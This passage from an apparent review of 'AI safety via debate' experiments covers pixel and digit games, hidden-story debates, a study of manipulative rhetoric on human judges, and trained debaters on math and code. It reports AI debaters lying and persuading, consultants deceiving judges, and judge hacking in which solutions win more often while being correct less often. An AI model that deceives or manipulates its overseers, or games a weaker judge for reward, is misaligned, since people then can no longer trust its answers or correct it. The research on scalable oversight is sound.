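- The debaters can see which animal it is, so the true answer is certain.
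- A judge who sees one or two pixels will find either animal plausible.
- The debaters know more than the judge.
- A complete argument would be a huge list of pixels and the relations between them, far too long for the debate.
- The revealed pixels are checkable facts.
- Random photographs provide an endless supply of questions, though every game still takes three people's time.

The game has no obvious connection to any bias and is quite unrealistic. It also fails the criterion about tells, which is why its designers did not trust the result. A judge can ask both debaters to spend 15 seconds naming as many details of the photograph as they can. The honest debater reads them off the picture, while the liar has to invent details that fit together and soon falters. An AI liar might not have this trouble, so the honest side's wins could reflect how slowly people make things up. Irving and colleagues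 usually limited how fast the judge could ask for information, to be fair to the liar, but then the result depends partly on the limit they chose. Irving and Askell decided not to run a full version of the experiment without designing it more carefully.

In *Debating for Better Reasoning* (2025), two AI models that can read images and text debate a question about a picture when their answers differ, and a less expert language model judges. Each debater argues only for the answer it believes. This avoids clumsy lying but leaves open whether a skilled liar would have won.

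### Why one pixel can settle a count

For some questions, the honest side's advantage can be proven. One example is how many bright pixels a 28 by 28 image contains, which debaters can settle by repeated halving, as with the count of primes. For example, Alice correctly says 150 and Bob says 151, while the judge has seen none of the image.

Each debater now gives a count for the top half and another for the bottom half. Alice says 82 and 68, Bob says 82 and 69. The judge checks that each pair adds up to the total that debater claimed. Since the totals differ, the counts must differ for at least one half, here the bottom one. The debaters split that half again and go on in the same way. If the larger part is always the disputed one, its size goes

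784 → 392 → 196 → 98 → 49 → 25 → 13 → 7 → 4 → 2 → 1

After at most ten splits, they disagree about a single pixel, and the judge looks at it to see whether it is dark, as Alice says, or bright, as Bob says.

Alice wins whatever Bob does, because all her counts are true. Bob loses even though his total was off by only one. If both totals had been wrong, the last pixel would have refuted only one of them. So a debater who counts correctly is sure to beat one who doesn't, but winning does not prove that a debater counted correctly.

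The debate takes fewer rounds because the debaters can make claims about whole regions of the image. If they could only reveal single pixels, as in Kovařík and Carey's model, guaranteeing the right answer would take 784 rounds.

The question "Is it a cat?" cannot be split in this way. The number of bright pixels in an image is the sum of the numbers in its two halves, but no similar rule combines answers about each half into an answer about whether the image shows a cat. If the top half shows an ear and the bottom half a paw, a debater could falsely claim that the animal is a cat while agreeing with the other debater on the colour of every pixel.

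The judge then has to decide which story fits the evidence better. In a sample game, one debater claims that a dog's floppy ear is the pointed ear of a cat. His opponent shows brick where the cat's head should be. He says the ear is sticking out from behind the bricks, she answers that there would then be a visible edge, and he resigns. But he might have said that the edge was in shadow, and such a debate could continue until the liar runs out of ideas. Longer arguments may also contain a faulty step that nobody can find.

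### How few bits the judge has to read

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, generalise the counting example. For a yes-or-no function *f* of *n* input bits, they ask how many bits a judge has to read, from the input and transcript together, to be sure of the right answer when one debater is honest and plays well. They call the smallest such number the debate query complexity of *f*, or DQC(*f*).

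Their main method is cross-examination. Suppose a circuit of *s* simple logic gates computes *f*. Alice writes down the output of every gate. Bob either accepts her work or gives the number of one gate whose output does not follow from its inputs. The judge reads that number, which takes log₂ *s* bits, and then three of Alice's values, the gate's output and its two inputs. This is enough to see whether the gate is wrong, so

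DQC(*f*) ≤ log₂ *s* + 3

If the answer can depend on any of the *n* input bits, the judge must also read at least log₂ *n* bits, which means ten for the 784 pixels. This is because a judge who reads *ℓ* bits, choosing each based on the earlier ones, can reach fewer than 2^*ℓ* different positions over all possible debates, and every input bit must be reachable.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that a judge who reads some constant multiple of log *n* bits can decide every function that debate can decide efficiently, and no others. Computer scientists call this class PSPACE/poly. Roughly, it contains every problem a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory and unlimited time, given some advice that depends only on the size of the input.

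They estimate that around 20 bits of a million-bit input need to be read, regardless of how complex the problem is. That seems optimistic, because 20 is the lower limit for a function that depends on every bit. For a circuit of a trillion gates, the upper limit from cross-examination is about 43 bits, which is still very little to read.

The theorem assumes that the debaters have unlimited computing power, that everyone knows *f* exactly, and that the judge never misreads a gate. It limits how much the judge reads but not how much the debaters write. Brown-Cohen and colleagues list as open questions whether debates between real language models behave like this, and what changes when the debaters' computing power is limited or the judge is itself an opaque model.

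The assumption about *f* excludes the cat example. A neural network that classifies photographs is a kind of circuit, so two debaters could use cross-examination to settle what the network outputs for a given photograph. But the network may be wrong, so settling its output would not establish what the animal is.

### Limiting how hard the debaters optimise

The 2018 experiment compared debate only with random pixels. A more recent series of experiments repeats the game with consultancy as a baseline. It uses MNIST digits, pictures of clothing and small colour photographs, along with an altered version of each that lacks the simplest statistical differences between the categories. The judge sees four of the 36 cells in each image. In consultancy, one agent names a category and picks all four cells, while in debate an opponent picks two of them to undermine the agent's claim. The consultancy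 is open, meaning that the agent names whichever category it can best defend before this judge.

The experimenters chose images partly because debate is often unnecessary for algorithmic problems, where a model can supply a program and a formal proof that it works. Images also let them leave out language, and with it the habits of honesty that language models learn in training. And when an image has only 36 cells, a computer can work out perfect play.

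Perfect play is also the most likely to exploit a judge's blind spots, so the experimenters varied how hard the agents optimised, using a method called quantilization. A quantilizer ranks all options and picks one at random from the top *k*, so it plays perfectly when *k* = 1 and randomly when *k* equals the number of options. They applied this to the choice of cells. An agent that picks its cells at random still names the category that the judge would favour on average over all 58,905 possible sets of four cells.

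With a frozen judge trained on random cells, the agent named the right category this often:

| Images | Random cells | Consultancy, perfect play | Debate, perfect play |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 93.5% | 90.4% | 95.3% |
| Digits, altered | 94.7% | 72.0% | 93.3% |
| Clothing | 79.4% | 72.6% | 79.6% |
| Clothing, altered | 72.5% | 50.6% | 73.6% |
| Photographs | 49.1% | 40.9% | 47.8% |
| Photographs, altered | 44.4% | 31.5% | 40.3% |

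At full strength, debate beats consultancy on all six sets, by up to 23 points. But even with the best setting of *k* for each set, it beats random cells by at most 2.9 points. As consultants optimise harder, they find the rare combinations of cells that mislead the judge, and adding an opponent helps mainly by preventing this. The large gain reported in 2018 may be due in large part to the baseline, in which the judge saw a single random draw of pixels.

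The experimenters also trained judges on the games, so the judges learned how agents select evidence. When judges could see the agent's claim, consultancy reached 94.4% on digits and the forms of debate reached between 88% and 94%. These judges had mostly learned to believe the claim. That was safe because training penalised them for believing false claims, which made such claims less likely to succeed. This training requires the right answers, which is why Irving and colleagues had frozen their judge. A trained judge shows what the best possible judge of this size would do, while a frozen judge is closer to a person who doesn't realise how the agents selected the evidence.

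In a further test, the agents could attach one extra bit to each cell as a minimal form of argument. They mostly used it to repeat their claim, and accuracy barely changed. We can't learn much from this about arguments in words, which can reduce the reasoning the judge has to do.

### What synthetic games are good for

These experiments exposed two faults in the rules that would have been expensive to discover with people. Like the original proposal, one version of the new game allowed both debaters to give the same answer. It scored them by the difference between the judge's scores for their two answers. When both named the same digit, the difference was zero whatever they revealed, so neither had a reason to reveal useful cells. Accuracy on digits fell to about 58% for judges who could not see the claims, slightly worse than with random cells. The experimenters then let the opponent name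 a digit only after all the cells were visible, and accuracy rose to 88% in the two-turn version and 81% in the four-turn version.

The other fault was in the judge's training. In one design, the judge learned to classify the agent's claim as correct or incorrect instead of naming the category. For ten of the thirteen judges, the agents' answers ended up no better than chance, even though the judges' training error fell steadily. With ten categories, a judge that rejects every claim from a guessing agent is right nine times out of ten, so the falling error did not show that training was working.

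Faults in a debate setup are easy to trace in a synthetic game because the answer key is sound and the debaters play almost perfectly, so the problem probably lies in the rules or the judge. An experimenter can test a new scoring rule on images of digits, comparing it with consultancy and random evidence, before recruiting anyone. If the rule fails there, she has lost some computing time, whereas the story debates of Michael and colleagues took seven months.

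Success in such a game is weaker evidence because most sets of four cells point towards the right digit, so even an agent that picks cells at random does well. But random lines from a book would rarely answer a question about its plot, so someone has to find the passage that does.

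## Hiding a text from the judge

In the hidden-story task, the debaters must find that passage, since they have read the text and the judge has not. Six experiments between 2022 and 2024 took their questions from the same dataset. The first two found no benefit from debate, but most of the later ones found some, so comparing them can show which parts of the design matter.

### From a story to a debate

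The dataset, QuALITY (short for "Question Answering with Long Input Texts, Yes!"), pairs passages of about 5,000 words, most of them science fiction stories, with multiple-choice questions. Turning a question into a debate takes five steps.

1. The experimenter picks a hard question with a reliable answer. The makers of the dataset gave each question to some annotators who had 45 seconds with the story and to others who had as long as they liked. If most of the hurried readers got it wrong and all the careful readers got it right, the answer is in the story but hard to find by skimming. Michael and colleagues also dropped questions that needed only a sentence or two of context, because a single quotation might settle them.
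2. She keeps two of the four options, the right answer and the most tempting wrong one, and assigns one to each debater.
3. The debaters get the story. The judge gets only the question and the two answers.
4. The debaters argue and quote. A program compares each quotation with the story and marks it as verified if it matches word for word.
5. The judge chooses an answer, often with a probability, and the experimenter compares it with the answer key.

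Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) give an example in *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* from a story about an alien ship with human passengers. The question is what the ship's main concern is. The right answer is delivering the passengers unharmed to its masters, and the wrong one is delivering them unharmed to bounty hunters. Both sides quote the line in which the ship says its masters will be displeased if the passengers arrive damaged. The dishonest side argues that bounty hunters typically want their captives undamaged. The honest side points out that the story never mentions bounty hunters.

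The quotation is genuine, so the program verifies it for both sides. The program can't verify that the text never mentions bounty hunters, because nobody can quote a sentence that isn't there. But a judge who hears both sides, unlike one who hears only one adviser, can reason that the dishonest side would have quoted a mention of bounty hunters if there were one. The same inference works in the cat-or-dog game, where a debater who leaves a pixel hidden in effect concedes its colour.

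The design meets most of the nine criteria for a debate task in ordinary language. Its answer key is fairly reliable, and the judge can trust the quotations. Tells are more of a problem. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) found that language models often conceded when they had to argue for a wrong answer. The models conceded less often when given the most tempting wrong answer, because a story is usually ambiguous enough to give them something to say.

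The judge's ignorance remains artificial, since anyone who wanted to know what the ship was after could read the story in about twenty minutes. The correct answer also depends on what the question writer had in mind. Michael and colleagues told their judges to look for the answer that the question writer had marked as correct, so some debates turned into arguments about what the writer probably meant. A person who asks an AI system a real question isn't trying to guess which answer someone else marked as correct.

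### Two experiments without a benefit

In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) hired 14 experienced writers to read the stories and argue for one of two answers. Each argument had at most 500 characters and came with one to three quotations. Each time a judge chose the answer a writer had defended, the writer earned a bonus of $0.10 if it was right and $0.50 if it was wrong.

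The judges were 194 crowdworkers, who had 90 seconds per question. They could look at the story, and clicking on a quotation took them to its place in the text. They alternated between three conditions: the story alone, the story with both writers' quotations, and the story with quotations and arguments. For about half of the questions, the wrong answer had misled hurried readers, and careful readers had picked it as the best distractor. On these questions, the judges were right 68.0% of the time with the story alone, 73.3% with quotations, and 71.7% with quotations and arguments.

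The quotations helped the judges, but the arguments did not. Parrish and colleagues suggested that the arguments might not have helped because the two writers worked independently, so neither pointed out faults in the other's case. In a survey, 21 of 91 judges also said that they had ignored the arguments from the start or stopped using them after finding them misleading. More time would probably not have changed much, since pilot judges did about equally well with 60, 90 and 120 seconds.

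The two-turn experiment tested the first explanation by adding rebuttals, in which professional writers attacked the existing arguments, again with quotations. The experimenters chose the better half of a pool of 32 judges and gave them five minutes per question, with the story still available. Judges answered 74.8% of questions correctly with only the story and the quotations, 72.8% with the first arguments added, and 72.2% with the rebuttals as well. These differences were not significant. Two readers graded a sample of the arguments above 7 out of 10 on average, so weak writing is not an obvious explanation.

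### Experiments that found a benefit

Michael and colleagues changed several things at once. Their judges never saw the story, could question the debaters, and decided after each round whether to go on. The experimenters ranked them by the average of this score:

score = log₂(*p*) − 0.05*t*

Here *p* is the probability the judge finally gave to the right answer and *t* is the number of extra rounds she asked for. A judge who stops at 50% with no extra rounds scores −1. One who is 90% sure scores −0.15 if right and −3.32 if wrong, so she does best on average by reporting what she believes. The small penalty for each extra round discourages her from continuing until the debaters have quoted most of the story.

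Judges were 84% accurate in debates and 74% accurate in consultancies, even though they saw more of the story in consultancies. Debates ended after 2.7 rounds on average and revealed 3.5% of the story, while consultancies took 4.0 rounds and revealed 5.8%. Consultants who argued for the wrong answer deceived the judge 40% of the time. The average score in consultancies was −1.24, so judges would have scored better by tossing a coin at the start. The two arms were not perfectly comparable, because the team began collecting debates in February 2023 but developed the consultancy baseline only in June, and the mix of participants changed in the meantime.

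When GPT-4 replaced the human debaters, the benefit disappeared. Judges were right in 78% of debates and 80% of consultancies. GPT-4 was bad at choosing evidence. In debates, 35% of the text it quoted repeated earlier quotations, compared with 3% for people.

Training might improve this. Radhakrishnan (2023), in *Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update*, trained debaters and a judge together, starting from versions of Anthropic's model Claude 2. Earlier models at Anthropic had failed to engage with their opponents over several rounds, so each debater wrote a single argument without seeing the other's. A debater's reward depended on how strongly the judge preferred its answer. The judge learned from the correct answers to a separate set of 1,586 questions.

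On 500 new questions, the judge's accuracy rose from 73.1% before training to 77.7% after it. A second judge, which saw only the questions and the two answers, stayed at about 67%, well above the 50% expected from guessing. The wrong answers may often sound wrong, or these public-domain stories may have been in the model's original training data. The trained judge's accuracy was almost 28 points higher than guessing would give, but only 11 points higher than that of the judge without arguments. Experimenters who use AI judges on published texts need to include a judge that sees no arguments for comparison.

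Khan and colleagues were the first to show a clear advantage for debate over consultancy with AI debaters. Two copies of GPT-4-Turbo debated for three rounds, and debates and consultancies were each limited to 900 words. The model wrote 16 versions of every speech, and a copy that had not seen the story picked the one most likely to convince the judge. The researchers selected 21 human judges from a group of 30. To avoid using the answer key, they chose people who agreed with one another and explained their verdicts well.

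| Judge | Question only | Assigned consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI model | 48% | 54% | 76% |
| People | 60% | 78% | 88% |

An AI judge that could read the story was right 92.5% of the time, so debate closed about 60% of the gap between a judge who knows nothing about the story and one who has read it. The human results rest on 953 judgments but only 47 questions, except for the question-only baseline, which the researchers collected later on other questions. People who could question the debaters did no better than people who read a finished transcript.

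Khan and colleagues also varied how persuasive the debaters were, by changing the model and the number of drafts it could choose from. More persuasive debaters made the AI judges more accurate, while more persuasive consultants made them less accurate. One possible reason is that the models already argued well for right answers and badly for wrong ones, so selection had more room to improve a consultant's arguments for wrong answers. In debate, selection helped the honest side more than the dishonest side. This is encouraging, but choosing the best of 16 drafts is mild optimisation, and Radhakrishnan found no strong relation between debater strength and judge accuracy.

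Khan and colleagues found a benefit where Michael and colleagues' AI debates had not, and better debaters can't be the whole reason. In an early trial, Khan and colleagues used the same GPT-4 model without selecting among drafts, and debate already did better than consultancy. They also fixed the number of rounds, whereas a quarter of the wrong verdicts in Michael and colleagues' human debates came from judges who stopped after one round. The prompts, judges and questions also differed, so the cause remains unclear.

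*Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) trained debaters by having a model debate itself, and compared debate with more than one kind of consultancy. In one kind, double consultancy, the judge reads a consultant's case for each answer, but the consultants do not respond to each other.

| What the judge read | Easier questions | Harder questions |
|---|---|---|
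| One consultant | 73.5% | 56.7% |
| Two consultants, no exchange | 82.2% | 62.0% |
| Debate | 82.5% | 65.7% |

Debate beat the single consultant by 9 points on both the easier and the harder questions. On the easier questions, nearly all of this gain came from hearing a second side. The exchange between the two sides added 0.3 points on the easier questions and 3.7 on the harder ones. Judges were about as accurate after one-turn debates as after two-turn debates.

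### What changed

| Experiment | Could the judge see the story? | With debate | Compared with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parrish and colleagues, one turn | For 90 seconds | 71.7% | 73.3% with quotations only |
| Parrish and colleagues, two turns | For 5 minutes | 72.2% | 74.8% with quotations only |
| Michael and colleagues, people | No | 84% | 74% with one consultant |
| Radhakrishnan | No | 77.7% | 67.0% with no arguments |
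| Khan and colleagues, AI judge | No | 76% | 54% with one consultant |
| Khan and colleagues, human judges | No | 88% | 78% with one consultant |

The number of turns does not explain why the results changed. Rebuttals made no difference in the two-turn experiment, and Radhakrishnan found that debates without rebuttals still produced a gain over a judge who saw no arguments. Better incentives for the later debaters are not a sufficient explanation either, since Parrish and colleagues' writers earned bonuses for convincing the judges.

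Two other changes seem more important. First, judges in the early experiments could look at the story, so they depended less on the debaters. Second, the comparison changed. Parrish and colleagues tested whether arguments help someone who already has quotations chosen by both sides. The later experiments tested whether a debate is better than a single adviser who may be lying, or better than no advice. Debate could pass the later tests and fail the earlier one, so the two sets of results don't contradict each other.

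Khan and colleagues compared debates with quotations alone, using an AI judge. The judge did worst when the debaters could argue but not quote, better when they could do both, and best when they could only quote. A debater who can only quote, like one in the digit game, can mislead only through its choice of evidence. Allowing arguments helps the dishonest side more, because it can then interpret true evidence falsely. The researchers let their debaters argue anyway, because people find such debates more natural to read and real uses of debate would include arguments.

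### Finding evidence or checking reasoning

These results support the main objection to hidden texts, that debaters may help the judge mostly by finding evidence rather than by making reasoning easier to check. In the two early experiments, judges could look at the story and already had quotations from both sides, and the arguments did not help them further.

The judges' own accounts support this. In a survey by Khan and colleagues, 81% of the 16 judges who replied said they relied mostly on quotations. The researchers also read the debates in which human judges had chosen wrongly. In 67% of them, the honest debater had picked poor quotations, often leaving out a line from the story that would have settled the matter. Judges made an invalid leap of logic in only 2% of these debates.

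Consultancy mostly fails for the same reason. In Khan and colleagues' experiment, judges had been unable to get the decisive evidence out of a dishonest consultant in 74% of the consultancies they got wrong. Michael and colleagues gave the same explanation for 52% of their failed consultancies. An opponent solves this by quoting what the consultant leaves out. So a large part of debate's measured benefit comes from making evidence hard to hide. That would be useful in practice, but it doesn't show whether a judge can follow a difficult proof or spot a subtle error in an experiment.

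Defenders of the design can reply that hiding a text leaves the judge's ability to reason intact. If the judge is a weaker model that sees the same material as the debaters, it may fail because it cannot follow a good argument, and the experimenter then learns about the model rather than about debate. This was a serious obstacle in 2023 and 2024. Even with hidden stories, GPT-3.5-Turbo judged less accurately when debates ran beyond two rounds, while GPT-4-Turbo stayed about as accurate. Radhakrishnan thought that a difference in ability was closer to how debate would eventually be used, but that hiding information was more likely to work with the models of the time and might show similar dynamics.

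Hidden texts also let the experimenter set the size of the gap, which is much harder with a gap in ability. Finding evidence is also a substantial part of the job, since a judge of a medical question cannot read every relevant trial and will depend on someone to point to the ones that matter. However, quotation checks only work if everyone trusts the source, and a medical trial can be wrong about a drug in a way that a story cannot be wrong about its own plot. Khan and colleagues add that a strong model may have learned things in training that it cannot trace to any document, and no program can verify those by matching text.

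An experimenter who uses hidden texts can measure how much of the benefit comes from evidence. She needs four groups of judges:

- the first sees only the question and the answers;
- the second also sees the quotations from a finished debate, without the arguments;
- the third reads the whole debate;
- the fourth reads the story.

The difference between the first two groups shows how much the evidence helps, and the difference between the second and third shows how much the arguments add. If the third group does no better than the second, the experiment has only tested how well debaters find quotations. The fourth group shows how much room for improvement was left. Questions whose answers the story only implies are the best test of whether the arguments help. Debaters also struggle with these questions, since the right answer was hard to demonstrate by quotation in 26% of the debates that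 Khan and colleagues' judges got wrong.

Verified quotations help only if the judge uses them properly. Khan and colleagues' AI judges sometimes believed unverified quotations despite being told not to, and the researchers had to revise the instructions to reduce this. The check can also be too strict. Radhakrishnan's program rejected quotations with innocent copying errors as well as those that debaters had made up.

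### Manipulative rhetoric in detective stories

A debater who quotes accurately can still present the evidence manipulatively. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, from October 2026, tests whether such manipulation works on people. The experimenters used four short detective stories with known solutions. In each debate, one AI debater accused the real culprit and the other accused an innocent suspect whom many earlier readers had thought guilty. The judges, who had not read the story, read six speeches in which each side described the scene, made its accusation and gave a rebuttal. The experimenters told the debaters to keep to the story's facts.

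Each story had one plain debate. The experimenters then had a model rewrite one side's accusation and rebuttal in one of four styles:

- anchoring, which exploits people's tendency to hold on to the first thing they hear;
- fallacies, such as a false choice between two options;
- jargon that sounds expert but adds nothing;
- verbosity, which exploits the tendency to take length for quality.

They applied each style to each side in two versions, which gives 4 × (1 + 4 × 2 × 2) = 68 debates. The analysis covered 369 people. Each person read one debate and named the culprit, and those who were right earned a bonus.

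| Style | Shift towards the manipulated side, in percentage points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Anchoring | 9.2 | −2.4 to 20.4 |
| Fallacies | 7.1 | −3.9 to 18.0 |
| Jargon | 7.2 | −3.9 to 17.8 |
| Verbosity | 11.1 | −0.8 to 22.3 |
| All four together | 8.6 | 2.9 to 14.2 |

The combined shift is significant (p = 0.002), but no single style is significant alone. Each style's estimate rests on only a fraction of the judges, so there is also no evidence that the four differ in strength. The rhetoric helped whichever side used it. Judges chose the first speaker 67% of the time when that speaker was manipulative and 50% of the time when the opponent was. The 8.6-point figure is about half of this difference because it is measured from a neutral debate.

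The experimenters showed each manipulated debate to six AI models and kept it only if, compared with the plain debate, at least one model changed its verdict towards the manipulated side and none changed away from it. Otherwise they generated a new version. The 8.6 points therefore come from rhetoric that had already worked on at least one AI judge, and ordinary jargon or long-windedness may have less effect. Someone worried about judge hacking might defend this selection, because a system that learns to win debates would also keep whatever works. But the experiment can't show how often a trained debater would discover such rhetoric on its own.

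A more serious limitation is that the opponent could not respond to the manipulation. The experimenters rewrote one side's speeches but left the other side's unchanged, so the opponent's rebuttal answered the plain version of the argument. Nobody in the debate could point out a false choice or ask what a technical term meant. Debate relies on such replies. The experiment therefore shows that unanswered rhetoric moves judges, but not how much of the effect would remain after a good answer. The verbose side also gave one additional reason for its accusation, and a reader convinced by that reason was not necessarily making a mistake.

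Recognising the manipulation may have helped some judges. After the verdict, the experimenters asked all the judges which side had seemed biased. The 88 who correctly named the manipulated side had chosen it 48% of the time, compared with 63% for the others. This difference is hard to interpret, because people who have just rejected a side may be more likely to call it biased.

Using only four stories also limits the result. Each style appeared on both sides of every story, so a suspect who looked guilty could not have produced the shift. But the main analysis treats the verdicts as independent and does not account for differences between stories. If rhetoric works much better in some mysteries than in others, the range of plausible effects for mysteries in general is wider than 2.9 to 14.2 points, and four stories are too few to tell how much wider.

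The stories matter even more for a second finding, about speaking order. Judges were right 63% of the time when the side accusing the real culprit spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. The average, about 52%, is close to chance, but the experiment cannot show whether the debates helped because it had no group that judged without one. The experimenters attribute the gap to the advantage of speaking first. But they kept the same order in every version of a story, with the culprit's accuser first in two stories and second in the other two, so differences between the stories could also explain the gap. Running each story in both orders would have separated the two explanations.

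## Mathematics, code and logic problems with exact answers

A judge given a mathematics problem has all the information needed to solve it, unlike a judge who has not read a story and depends on the debaters for facts. The debaters' only advantage is that they are better at mathematics, so debate can help only if checking a solution with their assistance is easier than finding one. For example, a judge might read a long program and miss that it crashes on an empty list. Once a critic points this out, the judge can check the claim by tracing that one case by hand.

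Direct answering is also a stronger baseline here, because a judge who can read the problem may well solve it alone, whereas a judge who hasn't seen the story is often close to guessing. Debate can then help only on the problems the judge would have got wrong, and it may talk the judge out of correct answers.

In debates on mathematics, code and logic problems, the gap between debaters and judge is one of capability instead of access to information. The correct answers come from a calculation or a set of tests instead of from agreement among readers.

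### Debate against direct answering

In 2024, Kenton and colleagues moved debate experiments from hidden texts to problems with exact answers. Three of their nine tasks hid an article from the judge, five showed everyone the same text, and one added images. Two of the five were GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and PrOntoQA, a set of artificial logic puzzles whose wrong answers are altered versions of the right ones. The other three were college-level exam questions on many subjects, questions chosen to test truthfulness, and GPQA without its article.

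Gemini 1.5 Pro played both debaters, and four models served as judges. Debate beat assigned consultancy on every task. On the five text tasks where nothing was hidden from the judge, how debate compared with direct answering depended on which model was judging.

| Judge | Debate compared with direct answering |
|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | Worse |
| GPT-3.5 | Better (p = 0.037) |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | No significant difference (p = 0.1) |
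| Gemini 1.5 Pro, the debaters' own model | Worse |

Kenton and colleagues think the weakest judge could not make use of the debates and the strongest had no gap to close, so the middle two are the most informative. Those two show a small benefit or none. The one favourable result is fragile, since the usual correction for four comparisons would require p below 0.0125.

Stronger debaters made judges more accurate on the tasks with a hidden article, but the trend was weaker on the others, where the judge depends less on the debaters. Cutting the debate from three rounds to one made no significant difference. Asking judges to reason step by step before the verdict tended to lower their accuracy or have no effect, perhaps because weak judges then preferred their own poor reasoning to the debaters' better reasoning. Kenton and colleagues point out that developers train models to answer questions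 and probably much less to judge debates, so direct answering may have had an unfair advantage.

A small replication in 2024 used only GSM8K. The experimenters generated 100 wrong answers with supporting solutions, set each against the right answer, and ran one-turn debates with seven models as debaters and four as judges. Debate did slightly better than assigned consultancy but did not consistently beat direct answering. More persuasive debaters did not make the judges more accurate. Some judges favoured debaters from their own model family. GPT-3.5 sided most often with GPT-3.5, and the smaller Llama 2 model sided most often with the larger one. A debater's persuasiveness, measured by how often it wins, may therefore partly depend on the judge's model family.

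### When a critic helps

By 2026 models were much stronger, and Elasky and colleagues could look for the conditions under which debate helps. In their version, a proposer writes a solution, a critic decides whether to agree with it, and a judge approves or rejects it. Neither the proposer nor the critic has to defend an answer it considers wrong. The baseline is open consultancy.

| Task | Debater and judge | Debater solves alone | Judge solves alone | Gain in macro-F1, in points |
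|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | 73.7% | 65.2% | 14.0 |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | 67.7% | 59.0% | 1.4 |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | 65.2% | 52.0% | −0.2 |
| Puzzles | Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | 62.5% | 12.5% | 14.0 |
| Puzzles | Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Opus 4.5 | 60.5% | 28.8% | 15.7 |

Debate helped three of the five pairings, and the gap in solving ability between debater and judge does not explain which three. In the first two rows, the debater outscores the judge by almost the same margin (8.5 and 8.7 points), yet one pairing gains 14 points from debate and the other gains almost nothing.

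Elasky and colleagues propose a condition with two parts. The first is that the critic must be better at telling right solutions from wrong ones than a judge who sees only the solution. In the two pairings without a gain, the critic was about as good as the judge. Every model was better at checking solutions than at producing them, but that did not help when the judge could check as well as the critic.

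Second, the judge has to check the critic's claims instead of just summarizing them. Where debate helped, judges did some checking of their own in 91% to 100% of the correct verdicts the researchers reviewed. The gpt-oss judge did so in 82% of them after consultancies but only 31% after debates. The need for checking may explain the odd 2024 result about step-by-step reasoning, since checking helps only a judge who can do it correctly.

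In these five pairings, the two parts of the condition were always both met or both unmet, so the experiment cannot show which one matters. Elasky and colleagues call the condition a hypothesis. It is still an easy test to run before a larger experiment. Researchers can take a sample of questions with reliable answers, compare the critic's verdicts with those of the judge alone, and read some transcripts to see whether the judge checks anything.

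Changing the judge can remove almost all of debate's gain over consultancy. When Elasky and colleagues gave the transcripts of the first pairing to a judge as large as the debaters, consultancy rose from 0.69 to 0.81 while debate stayed at about 0.84, so the gain fell from 14.0 points to 3.3. With a simpler prompt as well, the gain fell to 1.9 points and was no longer significant. Readers therefore need to know how well the judge did without debate to interpret the 14-point gain on code.

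Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, in *When does debate help a weak judge*, later added three sets of hard mathematics problems. They report that debate beat consultancy in five of eight pairings. In one of the five, gpt-oss on mathematics, the judge scored 0.746 after a debate and 0.682 after a consultancy, but 0.750 after seeing the solution with no argument. Debate beat consultancy there because one-sided advocacy had lowered the judge's score.

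In the same update, the larger Qwen judge had a recall on code of 0.875 when the critic was right and 0.466 when it was wrong. Elasky and colleagues conclude that judges probably often just accept the critic's answer, despite instructions to verify everything. A judge can apparently write out a check and still reach the same answer as the critic. This is harmless while the critic is trying to be right. In a comment, a researcher from earlier debate experiments objected that a critic free to agree is just an aid to grading. Elasky and colleagues agreed that their debates were not adversarial and plan to test both adversarial and non-adversarial debates under training.

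### Optimising without training

A debater in training changes its behaviour until it wins, so a judge who copes with today's debaters may not cope with ones trained to win. Because training is expensive, Gould and colleagues at Arcadia Alignment imitated it in *Debate with self-play best-of-n optimization* (2026) by generating many attempts and favouring those the judge liked.

For each question they generated 50 solutions, 50 critiques of each solution and 20 rebuttals of each critique. A weaker model scored every combination. Suppose a solution has rank *r* among *N*, where rank *N* is the judge's favourite. If we draw *n* solutions with replacement and keep the highest-ranked, we get this one with probability

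(*r*/*N*)^*n* − ((*r* − 1)/*N*)^*n*

The first term is the chance that no draw ranks above *r*, and the second is the chance that every draw ranks below it. With *N* = 50, the judge's favourite has a 2% chance of selection after one draw and an 18% chance after ten. The critic's selection works the same way but favours critiques that lower the judge's opinion of the solution. The experimenters could therefore raise the selection pressure on either side without generating new text.

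These experiments measured how often the selected solution was correct. The earlier experiments had measured the judge's verdicts, but developers want training to produce a model that gives better answers.

When the solver only had to convince the judge, more selection on programming problems led to judge hacking, where solutions won more often but were correct less often. Adding a critic removed this effect on programming problems and on proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer can check proofs. On ARC-AGI-1, the older and easier version of the coloured-square puzzles, selection helped by about 20 points even without a critic.

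Selecting better critiques had no detectable effect on any of the three tasks. This is a problem for debate because the original proposal relies on both sides improving together. Rebuttals helped with the programs and puzzles but reduced accuracy on the Lean proofs, where letting the solver think for longer worked better than debating.

The main results come from 28 questions. Each question took 52,500 debater calls and cost about $500, so it would be too expensive to add many more. The debaters also had to write without thinking first. Critics often listed and withdrew several supposed faults before reaching the real one, and by then the judge had stopped believing the critics. Better critics might therefore have made more difference.

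### Two training experiments

Two experiments published in 2026 used reinforcement learning to train debaters on mathematics problems. In both, one model learned to write solutions and to criticise them, a weaker model judged, and the experimenters used the true answers only to evaluate the results. The two experiments led to different conclusions about judge hacking.

Wells and colleagues used MATH, a set of competition math problems. Their debater, a Qwen3 model with 30 billion parameters, could already solve most of them, so they limited how long it could think. During training, the solutions became more accurate, but the critic learned to call solutions wrong whether or not they were, and the judge increasingly rejected correct ones.

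Solutions can improve even as the judge gets worse, because this kind of training depends on differences in reward between several attempts at the same problem. A judge who approves 20% of correct solutions and 5% of wrong ones rejects most correct solutions, but they still receive a higher average reward than wrong ones.

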